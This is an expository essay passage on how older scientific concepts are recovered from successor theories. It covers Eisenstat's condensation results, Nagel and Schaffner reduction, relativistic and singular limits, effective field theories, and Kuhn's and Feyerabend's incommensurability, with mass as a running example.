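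Eisenstat's objectivity theorem says that if two systems for the same questions are both perfect, a notebook in one, together with all the more widely tagged notebooks that go with it, determines the corresponding notebooks in the other. If the systems are only nearly perfect, the match is approximate and may also require some neighbouring notebooks into which information has leaked. The matching of two natural latents over the same observations is a special case.

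The natural latents theorem allows Bob's model to omit B. Under condensation, B can't be lost this way, because the notebooks must contain enough to reproduce each observation in full. However, B may be recoverable only in combination with A. Another desk could replace the notebook for B with one that records whether B matches A. That system is equally efficient, but its clerks need both this notebook and the one for A to work out B.

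Some sets of questions have no perfect or nearly perfect system. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin tosses, and let X₃ record whether they match. Any two of these answers are independent, so they share no information that a common notebook could hold. With three separate notebooks, answering all three questions takes three bits, although the answers contain only two. The theory also ignores the difficulty of computation, since it assumes the clerks can follow any instructions without effort. The rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag is important for the results, but it is hard to justify as a description of thinking.

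### Looser conditions for a match

A perfect system requires each observation, by itself, to reveal every concept that contributes to it. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a weaker standard, almost perfect condensation, and illustrated it with a bag of dice, each with its own random bias. Each observation is the sum of one roll of each of two particular dice. A single sum reveals little about either die, but each die contributes to many sums, and enough of them together reveal its bias. Under almost perfect condensation, a concept only has to be revealed by a sufficiently large group of the observations it affects. The standard also limits the number of concepts and requires different concepts to be nearly independent, apart from dependence that comes from broader concepts.

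If, in addition, no two shared concepts affect nearly the same observations, two such systems should match concept for concept. This condition matters because, in the dice example, nobody could tell from the sums which die had which bias if the same two dice always appeared together. Without the condition, Eisenstat expects a looser match, in which a small group of concepts in one system determines each concept in the other.

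A random walk illustrates the looser match. A walker moves one step up or down at each moment, with equal probability. The height at any moment mediates between the past and the future, so Alice can summarize the walk by noting the height at a moment near the middle, then doing the same for each half, and so on. Bob does the same but chooses different moments. No height on Bob's list corresponds to a particular height on Alice's, but a few of Bob's heights from around the same time give a good estimate of any one of hers. Alice's concepts can therefore be approximately recovered from Bob's, although Bob's model need not represent any of them. Eisenstat leaves open whether a closer match is possible.

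These conditions may still be too strict for ordinary scenes. Someone describing a view might use one variable for the position of a tree and others for the shapes of its branches. If the branches are much smaller than the tree, an observer can locate the tree without seeing any particular branch, so the variables are easy to separate. If a branch is nearly as large as the tree, the observer needs to see it to know the tree's approximate shape, so the two variables are hard to separate. Eisenstat has suggested judging a group of observations by their spread as well as their number, because ten measurements spread across a region give more information about its shape than ten in one corner. This could extend the theory to more cases, but does not by itself solve the problem of similar sizes.

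Condensation also assumes that both observers give the same probabilities to the same set of observations, so it offers no general guarantee for an observer whose predictions improve. It does cover an observer that gains a new instrument, if the instrument leaves the probabilities of the old observations unchanged. Suppose that two old observations, X₁ and X₂, both reveal the make and colour of a car, and the new one, X₃, reveals only the colour. A perfect system for all three keeps make and colour in separate notebooks, and the observer can recover the old combined concept from the pair. The same is true whenever the enlarged set of observations has a perfect system, because the notebooks that contribute to both X₁ and X₂ then form a natural latent over them, and so determine whatever natural latent the observer used before. But the enlarged set may not have a perfect system. For example,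 two independent coin tosses have one, but the set no longer does if the observer adds an instrument that reports whether they match.

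## Physics: deriving an older theory from its successor

The theorems on natural latents apply when an old and a new model agree about the readings that define a concept. In physics, a new theory often contradicts the old one everywhere, though only very slightly in familiar circumstances. Physicists can still try to derive the old results as approximations, and where they succeed, they can say how accurate those approximations are.

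### Nagel: derivation and bridge laws

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed that one theory reduces to another when its laws follow from the other's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, he set two conditions for cases in which the old theory uses a term that the new one lacks. An assumption, which philosophers call a bridge law, must connect the term to the new theory's vocabulary, and the old laws must follow logically from the new laws and the bridge laws together.

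Nagel's main example was the reduction of thermodynamics, the theory of heat and temperature, to statistical mechanics, which explains the same phenomena by the average behaviour of many molecules. The ideal gas law, PV = NkT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas of N molecules, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The mechanics of molecules deals with masses and velocities and has no term for temperature.

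Suppose N molecules of mass m move around a cubic box of side L. A molecule that approaches a wall at speed u bounces back, transferring momentum 2mu to the wall, and hits the same wall again after time 2L/u. Its average force on the wall is therefore mu²/L. Adding up these forces and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure. If the molecules move equally in all three directions, the result is PV = ⅔NE, where E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule.

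The bridge law is E = (3/2)kT, the formula LAMMPS uses to compute temperature, rewritten for the average molecule. At 300 kelvin, the average energy E is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Substituting (3/2)kT for E gives PV = NkT. The derivation also assumes that the molecules take up no space and do not attract or repel one another, so PV = NkT is only approximately true of real gases.

Lawrence Sklar held that some bridge laws state identities that scientists discovered by experiment. Physicists found, for example, that light waves are electromagnetic waves, not merely that the two occur together. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, asks whether a theory has really reduced another if the derivation needs bridge laws that belong to neither. For recovering an old concept, it matters little whether a bridge law states an identity or links two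 quantities that always go together, because either kind gives a rule for calculating the old quantity from the new ones. But somebody has to find the rule, and the new theory alone does not show which of its many possible averages corresponds to the reading on a thermometer.

### Schaffner: deriving a corrected theory

Nagel thought reduction was simplest when both theories used the same terms, and he gave Galileo's law of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics as an example. Sklar pointed out that Galileo's law does not strictly follow from Newton's theory. Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory the acceleration increases as the body nears the Earth. Over a fall of 100 metres, it rises by about 3 parts in 100,000. Newton's theory therefore implies that Galileo's law is false, although very nearly true.

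Kenneth Schaffner amended Nagel's account so that physicists derive a corrected form of the old theory from the new one. Bridge laws link the corrected theory's terms to those of the new theory. The corrected theory must predict more accurately than the original and be "strongly analogous" to it, and the new theory must indicate why the original worked as well as it did. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (Butterfield, 2014) notes that Nagel himself came to accept what he called approximative reduction.

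Schaffner's amendment helps answer an objection that Paul Feyerabend raised in 1962. Classical thermodynamics defines temperature using idealized heat engines and a second law without exceptions. Statistical mechanics allows exceptions, so Feyerabend argued that none of its quantities could play the old role of temperature. Most physicists now accept that the old concept needed a modification, which is very small for large objects. If a gas of single atoms exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature, its average energy per atom typically fluctuates by a fraction √(2/(3N)), where N is the number of atoms. That is about 8% for a hundred atoms and about five parts in a trillion for a litre of argon. Whether the word "temperature" keeps its meaning is a separate dispute, which also arises for "mass" in relativity.

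Explaining why an old theory worked does not always preserve the things it posited. Statistical mechanics contains no heat fluid, but it can explain why the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, got some results right. Sklar distinguished explaining a theory from explaining it away. Schaffner's requirement of a strong analogy is meant to separate the two, but "strong" is vague, and physicists can often replace it with a number.

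### Kinetic energy in relativity

In 1973 Thomas Nickles observed that philosophers and physicists use the word "reduce" in opposite directions. Philosophers say that Newtonian mechanics reduces to relativity, because Newton's laws follow from relativity. Physicists say that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics at low speeds, because its formulas approach Newton's as the ratio of an object's speed to the speed of light goes to zero.

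The kinetic energy of a body shows how this works. Newton's formula is ½mv². The relativistic formula is mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), which looks nothing like it. But for any speed below c, the relativistic formula equals a series:

½mv² (1 + ¾v²/c² + ⅝v⁴/c⁴ + …)

The first term is Newton's energy and the others are corrections, which shrink rapidly at low speeds.

| Speed | Relativistic energy divided by Newtonian energy | Same ratio, keeping only the first correction |
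|---|---|---|
| Earth in its orbit (29.8 km/s) | 1.0000000074 | 1.0000000074 |
| 0.1c | 1.0076 | 1.0075 |
| 0.5c | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| 0.9c | 3.2 | 1.6 |

At the Earth's orbital speed, the two theories differ by about 7.4 parts in a billion. At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula is still accurate to within 1%, and a single correction removes nearly all of the error. At 0.9c the formula is badly wrong, and the first correction removes only part of the error. As the speed approaches c, the ratio of the relativistic value to the Newtonian one grows without limit. Fritz Rohrlich regarded such limits as a form of rigorous derivation, which gives Schaffner's "strong analogy" a definite meaning.

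The boundary of the older theory's domain depends on the observer's instruments. An observer who measures kinetic energy to within 1% cannot distinguish Newtonian from relativistic mechanics below about 0.115c, or 35,000 km/s, while one who measures it to one part in a million can do so at speeds above about 350 km/s. A more capable observer therefore has a narrower range in which the old concept is as good as the new one, but the old concept remains just as accurate within a stated error.

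A physicist who uses relativity can calculate ½mv² exactly at any speed, since the theory includes both mass and velocity. But at high speeds, ½mv² does not equal the work needed to bring the body up to speed, and it does not stay constant in collisions that conserve relativistic energy. The errors in the table therefore measure how closely the old laws hold for ½mv², not how hard it is to calculate. The quantity is worth recovering to the extent that those laws hold.

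The derivation works in only one direction. In a review of Robert Batterman's book *The Devil in the Details*, Hooker calls Newtonian mechanics a "degenerate idealization" of relativity, because no assumption added to it would restore the structure of space and time that the limit removes. By contrast, a physicist can recover the full motion of a pendulum from the law for small swings by restoring the neglected angle in the same analysis of forces. Hooker also notes that taking a limit rarely recovers all of an older theory. Relativity and Newtonian mechanics fit together unusually well, while statistical mechanics and thermodynamics are among the most uneven pairs.

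### Regular and singular limits

The relativistic limit is regular, meaning that the results change smoothly into the old ones as v/c shrinks to zero. In a singular limit, the result at zero differs in kind from the results near zero. For example, the equation εx² + x − 9 = 0 has two solutions when ε is 0.001, about 8.92 and −1,009. As ε shrinks to zero, the first approaches 9 and the second goes to minus infinity. When ε is zero, the only solution is 9.

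Batterman (1995), in *Theories between theories*, compared the relativistic limit with two others. Wave optics gives way to ray optics, which treats light as travelling along lines, as the wavelength goes to zero. Quantum mechanics gives way to classical mechanics as Planck's constant goes to zero. Since Planck's constant is fixed, physicists mean that it becomes negligible compared with the system's action, a quantity with the same units. Both of these limits are singular, and Berry (2002), in *Singular Limits*, holds that most limits between physical theories are.

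*Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry, 2001) gives the simplest case. Two beams of light from a common source, each of intensity 1, travel in opposite directions through the same space. Ray optics gives a combined intensity of 2 everywhere. Wave optics gives 4cos²(2πx/λ), where x is position and λ is wavelength. This swings between 0 and 4 and repeats every half wavelength. As the wavelength shrinks, the swings get closer together but not smaller, so the intensity at a point never settles to 2.

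The old result is the average of the swings, and any real detector takes an average. If a detector blurs positions by a standard deviation of half a wavelength, about 250 nanometres for green light, its reading differs from 2 by at most three parts in a billion. Thomas Young gave essentially this reply two centuries ago to a critic who thought the wave theory implied visible stripes on every wall. An observer therefore needs both the limit and a fact about detectors to recover the rule that two beams are twice as bright as one. An observer with a fine enough detector would see the stripes but could still calculate their average.

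### Do singular limits prevent reduction?

Batterman concluded from the singular limit that "no reductive relation obtains" between quantum and classical mechanics. Rosaler (2015), in *"Formal" vs. "Empirical" Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction*, replied that the conclusion depends on what reduction requires. Formal reduction requires the old theory's mathematics to be a special or limiting case of the new theory's. Empirical reduction requires only that the new theory can model, at least as precisely, every real system that the old theory models well. Rosaler argues that singular limits block at most formal reduction, and that nobody has shown why empirical reduction would need the limit to be smooth.

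Empirical reduction is closer to refinement, since both tolerate approximation. It guarantees that the new theory can match the old theory's predictions, but not that it preserves the old concepts. To recover the classical concept of a ball's position, for example, a physicist must also specify which quantum quantity corresponds to it, such as the centre of a narrow wave packet.

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argued that a physicist can often deduce the old behaviour even when the limit is singular. The physicist deduces it after taking the limit, but a weaker version already appears before the limit. He illustrates this with a series of graphs, one for each N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each is flat at −1 on the left and at +1 on the right, with a straight slope between −1/N and 1/N. Every graph is continuous, but the limit jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. This change looks mysterious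 if one considers only continuity. However, when N is a million, the graph differs from the limit only within a millionth of zero.

The magnetization of a simple model magnet behaves in nearly this way as the field around it reverses. The change is smooth for any finite number of atoms, becomes steeper as the number grows, and is a true jump only for an infinite magnet. Similarly, a kettle contains finitely many molecules, so statistical mechanics never gives a perfectly sharp change from liquid to vapour, but the change is so steep that treating it as sharp causes no detectable error. Butterfield concludes that physicists use infinite models because they are convenient and accurate, and need not believe that anything infinite exists. His worked examples of singular limits are fractals and phase transitions such as boiling. He says the same reasoning covers optics and quantum mechanics, but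 refers to other work for the details.

Berry's estimate for Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, shows that a small parameter is not always enough to recover an older theory from its successor. Hyperion tumbles chaotically, so any uncertainty about its motion grows by a factor of about 2.7 every hundred days. Quantum mechanics eventually suppresses chaos in an isolated system. Although Hyperion's angular momentum is roughly 10⁵⁸ times Planck's constant, the time needed to suppress the chaos is only about 37 years, because it increases with the logarithm of that number.

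Astronomers do not expect Hyperion to stop tumbling chaotically, because it is not isolated. Sunlight constantly strikes it, and a single photon disturbs its quantum state enough to destroy the interference that would otherwise suppress the chaos. Physicists call this process decoherence. Berry roughly estimates that it takes about 10⁻⁵³ seconds, though he warns against taking the figure literally. The classical description of Hyperion therefore follows from quantum mechanics once the moon's surroundings are included. A quantum model of the moon alone would give the wrong motion after a few decades, while the classical theory would still be right.

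Decoherence explains why interference between the possible states of a large object becomes undetectable, but physicists still dispute how a single definite outcome arises. Berry describes the gap between the continuous energies of classical mechanics and the separate energy levels of quantum mechanics as logically unbridgeable, and calls the two theories incommensurable in this respect. He adds that this makes no practical difference. The levels of Hyperion's rotation are about 10⁻³⁹ joules apart, while its rotational energy is about 10¹⁹ joules, so no instrument could resolve them.

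Explaining some phenomena may require the older theory's concepts even after its successor arrives. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness at caustics, the lines and surfaces where rays focus, such as a rainbow. Wave optics replaces the infinity with a bright band and adds faint extra arcs inside the main bow. Berry notes that physicists worked out these patterns by starting from the caustics of ray theory, and only later established the full connection with the wave equations. Batterman argues that any explanation of the patterns must refer to rays as well as waves. Hooker disagrees, arguing that using a word in an explanation does not commit anyone to believing that the thing it names exists. For example, someone might explain reports of flying saucers by saying that a cloud looked like one.

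On Batterman's view, a physicist who explains rainbows must represent rays, even though waves are the more fundamental description. Hooker's view implies that rays are a useful shorthand that a sufficiently capable physicist could do without. Historically, the concept of rays helped people find the explanation, which is compatible with both views.

### Effective theories and heavy particles

So far, each derivation has started from a known successor. A more general result would show that a large-scale law depends so little on small-scale details that it will also survive small-scale theories nobody has thought of yet. Butterfield discusses a simple example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. A roulette wheel has N narrow arcs, alternately red and black. Nobody knows how the croupier spins it or how friction slows it, so some regions of the wheel may be more likely than others to stop at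 the pointer. As long as the probability varies smoothly around the wheel, neighbouring red and black arcs have almost equal chances, and the difference between the total chances of red and black shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. A better theory of friction would change the probability of each region but leave the chance of red close to one half.

An effective theory is a description that includes only the variables that matter within a certain range, usually below some energy. Pich's *Effective Field Theory* (1998) uses the idea to explain why the sky is blue. Visible light has too little energy to excite the atoms that scatter it, so it cannot reveal their internal structure. The symmetries of electromagnetism and the need for consistent units then imply that the scattering grows as the fourth power of the light's energy. Blue light with a wavelength of 450 nanometres therefore scatters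 about 4.4 times as strongly as red light at 650 nanometres. A different theory of the atom's interior could change the overall amount of scattering, but not this ratio. The reasoning fails when the light has nearly enough energy to excite the atoms.

Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay is the standard historical example. In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. In the early 1930s Fermi treated the four particles as interacting at a single point, with a strength now written G_F. In the electroweak theory, which came decades later, the neutron emits a particle called the W boson, which then turns into the electron and the antineutrino. The W has a mass of about 80 GeV, compared with about 1 GeV for the proton.

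Exchanging a W contributes a factor of about g²/(M² − q²) to the calculation, where g is the strength with which the W interacts, M is its mass and q is the momentum it carries, in matching units. In beta decay q is tiny compared with M, so the factor is almost exactly the constant g²/M², and the exchange acts like the direct contact between four particles in Fermi's theory. Pich gives the bridge law for Fermi's constant, G_F, as G_F/√2 = g²/8M². Doubling both g and M leaves G_F unchanged, so the map from g and M to G_F is many-to-one.

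The relative error of Fermi's theory is roughly the square of the decaying particle's mass divided by the square of the W's mass. For the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, that is about two parts in a million, and for the still heavier tau it is about five parts in 10,000. Neutron decay releases only the energy from the small mass difference between neutron and proton, so the error is about three parts in ten billion. If the strength of the interaction is set from the muon's lifetime, Fermi's theory implies that 17.77% of taus decay into an electron and two neutrinos. Experiments at the time of Pich's lectures gave 17.786%, with an uncertainty of 0.072 percentage points.

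Fermi's theory breaks down at around 100 GeV, according to *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019), because experiments at such energies can detect the W. Physicists could have predicted the failure without knowing about the W, because the scattering probabilities calculated from Fermi's theory grow with the particles' energy until they exceed one. *Building light nuclei from neutrons, protons, and pions* points out that Fermi could also have estimated the mass of a heavy particle responsible for the decay. Putting g = 1 into the bridge law gives 123 GeV, about one and a half times the W's actual mass.

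Quantum corrections make the success of Fermi's theory more surprising. They include the fleeting effects of particles of every mass, so an undiscovered heavy particle might in principle upset any low-energy prediction. In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone showed that this does not happen in a class of theories where massless force-carrying fields interact with heavy particles. At energies far below the heavy mass, the heavy particles only adjust the values of the low-energy theory's parameters, apart from corrections that shrink as the heavy mass grows. Experimenters measure those parameters anyway, so they can use the low-energy theory without knowing that the heavy particles exist. This is how physicists could develop quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, before they knew the larger theory that contains it.

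Butterfield (2014) treats decoupling as support for Nagel. As the energy falls, the interactions that an effective theory neglects contribute less and less, and he sees this as a series of Nagelian reductions. Decoupling is also a reason to expect refinement, with future theories of very small distances leaving present low-energy concepts intact as approximations.

### Where decoupling fails

Appelquist and Carazzone proved their theorem for a specific kind of field theory, as *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory* (2017) emphasizes, and argued that it holds much more widely. According to *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019), the theorem therefore supports a picture of nature as a set of nearly independent domains only if its conditions hold for effective field theories in general. These conditions include a full theory of a mathematically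 well-behaved type, called renormalizable, and a wide gap between the light and heavy masses.

The weak interaction violates the decoupling theorem's conditions. The thesis *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms and Related Topics* calls it a prominent example of non-decoupling. The top quark is very heavy, but physicists cannot simply delete it, because the theory needs it as the partner of the much lighter bottom quark. In the electroweak theory, quarks also get their mass from interacting with the Higgs field, so a heavier top quark interacts more strongly with that field, and some of its effects at low energy grow with its mass. Fermi's theory is still an accurate approximation because the W is heavy, which makes the interactions that remain after removing it weak. The theorem does not explain this accuracy, because it excludes interactions of that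 kind.

The strong interaction binds quarks into protons, neutrons and lighter particles called pions. At low energies it is too strong for physicists to connect its high-energy and low-energy forms by the usual method of adding successively smaller corrections. *Kaon decays and other hadronic processes in lattice QCD* (2021) notes that an effective theory of pions exists nevertheless. The form of this theory follows largely from the symmetries of the theory of quarks, but its parameters have to come from experiments or large computer simulations. Pions still exist in the theory of quarks, but physicists do not derive their behaviour by expanding a formula, as they do with Newton's kinetic energy.

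### When only a few parameters matter

Much of science lacks theorems like Appelquist and Carazzone's. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, proposed a way to measure how strongly large-scale observations depend on small-scale details. They calculated how much a model's predictions change when each combination of its parameters changes slightly. A "stiff" combination has a large effect, so data determine it quickly, while a "sloppy" one has so little effect that data hardly constrain it and good predictions don't require knowing its value.

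Their first model has particles that hop along a line of sites. Seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays where it is or moves up to three sites in either direction at each step. To an observer who looks after a single step, all seven parameters matter equally. After several steps, some combinations of parameters matter many orders of magnitude more than others. The combinations that matter most determine the rate at which particles appear or vanish, the average drift, and the diffusion constant, which measures how quickly the particles spread. The other combinations affect only the finer shape of the distribution.

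Suppose all seven moves are equally likely. The mean squared jump is then 4, so after 100 steps the particles have a standard deviation of 20 sites. A rival theory in which each particle always jumps two sites, left or right with equal probability, gives the same spread and nearly the same bell curve. An observer who sees the particles only as a blurred cloud could not tell which theory is right and would not need to. An observer who can see single sites would notice that particles following the rival theory never land on odd-numbered sites. This observer needs a finer theory, but can calculate the old diffusion constant from either set of probabilities.

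The second model is a grid of 64 × 64 tiny magnets, with 13 parameters for the outside field and how nearby magnets affect each other. Machta and colleagues set it at its critical point, the temperature at which fluctuations occur at every scale, so averaging does not smooth them away. They assumed that an observer sees only half of the magnets, then a quarter, and so on. Two combinations of parameters, which correspond to the outside field and the distance from the critical temperature, kept almost all of their effect on what the observer sees, while the effect of the others shrank at each step. Large-scale concepts can therefore be insensitive to small-scale details even when no smooth average exists.

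Machta and colleagues found similar hierarchies in models of radioactive decay, cell signalling and a neural network. In the widest ranges they plotted, measuring the least important combination would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the most important. *Invariance before structure* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why neural networks with different designs and starting points develop similar internal representations.

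Compression depends on what the observer measures. Neither the hopping model nor the grid has a hierarchy when the observer sees every microscopic detail, and Machta and colleagues expect none when experiments measure one parameter at a time. In both models, the hierarchy requires observations at a much larger scale than the underlying process. In sciences without this separation of scales, researchers may still find that a few combinations of parameters matter most, but they have no systematic way to derive a simpler theory from the detailed one. The calculation also varies only the parameters of a single model, so it shows that predictions hold despite errors in those parameters, but not what happens when a new theory replaces the model's variables.

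## Whether terms keep their meaning across a change of theory

Physicists who derive Newton's mechanics from relativity show that the two theories give nearly the same numbers at low speeds. In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend separately argued that such a derivation does not recover Newton's theory, because the words in the derivation no longer mean what Newton meant by them. Both called successive theories of this kind incommensurable, a mathematical term for lengths that no common unit can measure exactly, such as the side and diagonal of a square.

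Their best-known example is mass. For Newton, a body has the same mass however fast it moves. Many twentieth-century textbooks on relativity instead gave a moving body the "relativistic mass" M = m/√(1 − v²/c²), where m is its mass at rest. M is 0.5% larger than m at a tenth of the speed of light and 2.3 times as large at nine tenths. Kuhn wrote that Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einsteinian mass is convertible with energy (quoted in Rivadulla 2004, *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*). Physicists can measure the two in the same way at low speeds, he added, but "even then they must not be conceived to be the same".

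Feyerabend accepted that measurements of classical and relativistic mass agree in the domain where scientists first used the classical concept, but he denied that they measure the same thing. Classical mass is a property of the body alone, whereas he took relativistic mass to be a relation between the body and a frame of reference, the state of motion from which someone describes the body. He also held that nobody can define the exact classical concept in relativistic terms without implying that light travels infinitely fast. He concluded that physicists who accept relativity must abandon the classical concepts completely, even when they describe observations.

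This position combines three claims that are easily confused: that meanings shift, that translation fails, and that nobody can compare the two theories' predictions. The mass example shows that a term's meaning can shift without the old abstraction being replaced. If measured values agree at low speeds, a physicist can calculate the old quantity from the new theory to within a tiny error, even if the meaning of "mass" has changed.

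### Kuhn's narrower version

In 1962 Kuhn applied incommensurability to scientists' problems, methods and perceptions as well as their vocabulary. He later equated it with untranslatability in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, and confined it to small sets of connected terms, such as Newton's "force", "mass" and "weight". Students learn to measure force with a spring balance, which requires Hooke's law (a spring pulls in proportion to how far it stretches) and Newton's third law (forces come in equal and opposite pairs). They learn mass from the second law, as the ratio of the force on a body to its acceleration. Because the laws help to fix what the words mean, a scientist who changes the laws tends to change the meanings of several words at once.

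Kuhn later described the obstacle as one of classification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, his "no-overlap principle" says that two kinds in one vocabulary cannot share members unless one kind includes the other. For example, no dog is also a cat. Ptolemy classed the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. Both classed Mars as a planet, so their two classes overlap, but neither includes the other. On Kuhn's view, a Copernican therefore cannot simply add Ptolemy's word to the vocabulary.

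Yet a Copernican can work out which bodies Ptolemy called planets. They are the seven that regularly move against the background of stars, as seen from the Earth with the naked eye: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The positions and orbits in the Copernican model determine this list, though the labels "star", "planet" and "moon" do not. A Copernican can therefore recover Ptolemy's concept, even though the word has no translation by Kuhn's standard, because no Copernican kind both has these seven members and obeys the laws that Ptolemy expected them to obey.

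Kuhn thought that people could understand concepts they could not translate. He argued that a historian can learn an old vocabulary without translating it, as a child learns a first language, and so become bilingual, but must keep the two vocabularies apart. Kuhn had done this with Aristotle, whose word for "motion" covered every change between two end points, including growth. Feyerabend also thought that one person could use incommensurable concepts on different occasions, though never in the same argument. Both allowed old and new concepts to coexist, but Kuhn recovered Aristotle's concept from Aristotle's books and could not have got it from modern physics alone.

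### Reference fixed by causal contact

In 1967 the philosopher Israel Scheffler replied that two theories can contradict each other if their words refer to the same things, even if the words differ in meaning. Two astronomers may have very different ideas of the Moon and still disagree about how far away it is. But Kuhn and Feyerabend held that reference changes too. Sankey's *Incommensurability and Theory Change* traces their view to the assumption that a description fixes what a word refers to, so that the word refers to something else if scientists revise the description.

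Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam rejected that assumption. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), Putnam argued against the traditional doctrine that the meaning of a term is a concept. On the causal theory of reference, people first attach a word to a kind of thing when they have samples of it, and later speakers refer to the same kind because their use of the word traces back to that event. For example, the people who named water had samples of H₂O in front of them, so they were referring to H₂O long before anyone knew chemistry. On this view, scientists could discard nearly everything they believed about a kind and still be talking about it.

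The causal theory of reference has well-known faults. Sankey points out that "atom", "electron" and "gene" seem to have changed their reference since they were introduced. Pointing at a sample also does not settle which kind a new word names, because a sample belongs to many kinds at once, as the same animal is a poodle, a dog and a mammal. Nola (1980) argued that if scientists could introduce a term simply as "whatever causes these effects", nobody could explain how they later discover that a term such as "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, describes the resulting dilemma. Critics say that causal contact makes reference too easy, while descriptions alone make it too fragile to survive a change of theory. Sankey, Nola and Hao all combine the two, so that contact largely determines what a term refers to and some description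 narrows the choice. Sankey concludes that theories about the same domain will always share enough reference to contradict each other, and that the thesis of incommensurable meanings has collapsed.

Kuhn, by contrast, thought that in a revolution scientists set the references of a whole group of connected terms again, so an act of naming fixes a term's reference only until the next revolution.

Even if the causal theory of reference were entirely right, it would not show that old concepts survive. Suppose doctors name a disease after its typical fever and attribute it to an excess of one of the body's fluids, and later doctors trace it to a bacterium. Both groups are talking about the same disease, which explains how they can disagree about it, but nobody can calculate the supposed excess of fluid from facts about bacteria.

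### Which mass Newton meant

Causal contact cannot settle what Newton's term "mass" referred to, because every body he weighed or timed has both a rest mass m and a relativistic mass M, and the two hardly differ at the speeds he could study. For a one-kilogram body moving as fast as the Earth in its orbit, the difference is about five micrograms.

Many physicists avoid the question by denying that M is a mass. Okun (1989) argues in *The Concept of Mass* that modern relativity has only one mass, Newton's m, which does not vary with speed. Physicists can calculate it from a body's energy E and momentum p by the formula m²c⁴ = E² − p²c². Suppose a body passes an observer at 0.6c. The observer finds that E is 1.25mc² and pc is 0.75mc², so E² − p²c² is (1.25² − 0.75²)m²c⁴, or m²c⁴. Someone travelling with the body finds an energy of mc² and no momentum, which also gives m²c⁴. Observers moving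 at different speeds therefore measure different energies and momenta but calculate the same m.

Rivadulla concludes that "mass" refers to the same property in both theories, and cites a 1948 letter in which Einstein recommended using only the rest mass. Brown (2007) reported in *On the concept of mass in relativity* that the use of relativistic mass had been declining for fifteen years, partly because of standard practice in particle physics. Modern usage alone cannot establish what Newton meant, but the formula counters Feyerabend's argument because it shows that relativity contains a mass that belongs to the body alone.

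Identifying Newton's mass with rest mass answers only part of Kuhn's point, which also concerned energy. In Newton's mechanics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, but this is not true of rest mass. A helium nucleus has about 0.75% less rest mass than the two protons and two neutrons that form it, because they release energy when they bind. Relativistic mass is energy divided by c², so its total is the same before and after binding, if one counts whatever carries the energy away, but unlike Newton's mass it depends on speed. Neither quantity has all the properties that Newton gave to mass, and as late as 2000 Max Jammer, a historian of physics, saw no cogent reason to identify rest mass with Newton's.

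In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to rest mass and partly to relativistic mass. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass. On Field's account, a statement Newton made about mass is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. Otherwise there is no fact of the matter about whether it is true.

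Field returned to the idea in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, where he discussed the term "heavier than" before Newton distinguished mass from weight. If a rock on the Moon has more mass but less weight than a rock on the Earth, neither is definitely "heavier" in the old sense. If one rock has both more mass and more weight, it is definitely heavier. "More massive than" works the same way. A one-kilogram body moving at half the speed of light has a relativistic mass of about 1.15 kilograms, so whether it is more massive than a 1.1-kilogram body at rest depends on whether "mass" means relativistic mass or rest mass. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two readings conflict only if the bodies' rest masses differ by less than five parts in a billion.

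The philosopher John Earman replied in 1977 that there is strong evidence that Newton's term denoted rest mass alone. The concept survives whether Field or Earman is right. A physicist who uses relativity can calculate both m and M, and the difference between them limits how far either can be from what Newton meant. If Field is right, Einstein drew a distinction that Newton could not draw, as happens in refinement. Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss, in which case some of our own terms are indeterminate in ways we cannot yet detect.

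Philosophers have also used partial reference to interpret less successful theories as approximately true. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* (2014) names the phlogiston theory alongside Newtonian dynamics. Physicists can calculate how good the approximation is for mass, and an interpretation without such a figure gives weaker evidence that a concept survived.

Gerhard Schurz's correspondence theorem does not rely on terms sharing a meaning across theories. In *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011), he considers two theories that both succeed in some domain. Under certain conditions, the theoretical expressions responsible for the older theory's success correspond, within that domain, to expressions in the newer one. One of his two examples is classical and relativistic mass.

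### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense. If we could translate nothing that some beings said, we would have as much reason to doubt that they were speaking a language as to think they were speaking a radically different one. To count it as a rival description of the world, we would have to suppose that it was mostly true but untranslatable, and Davidson held that we cannot understand truth independently of translation. He also argued that interpreters must assume speakers are right about most things to work out what their words mean. He remarked that Kuhn himself described past science very well in modern language.

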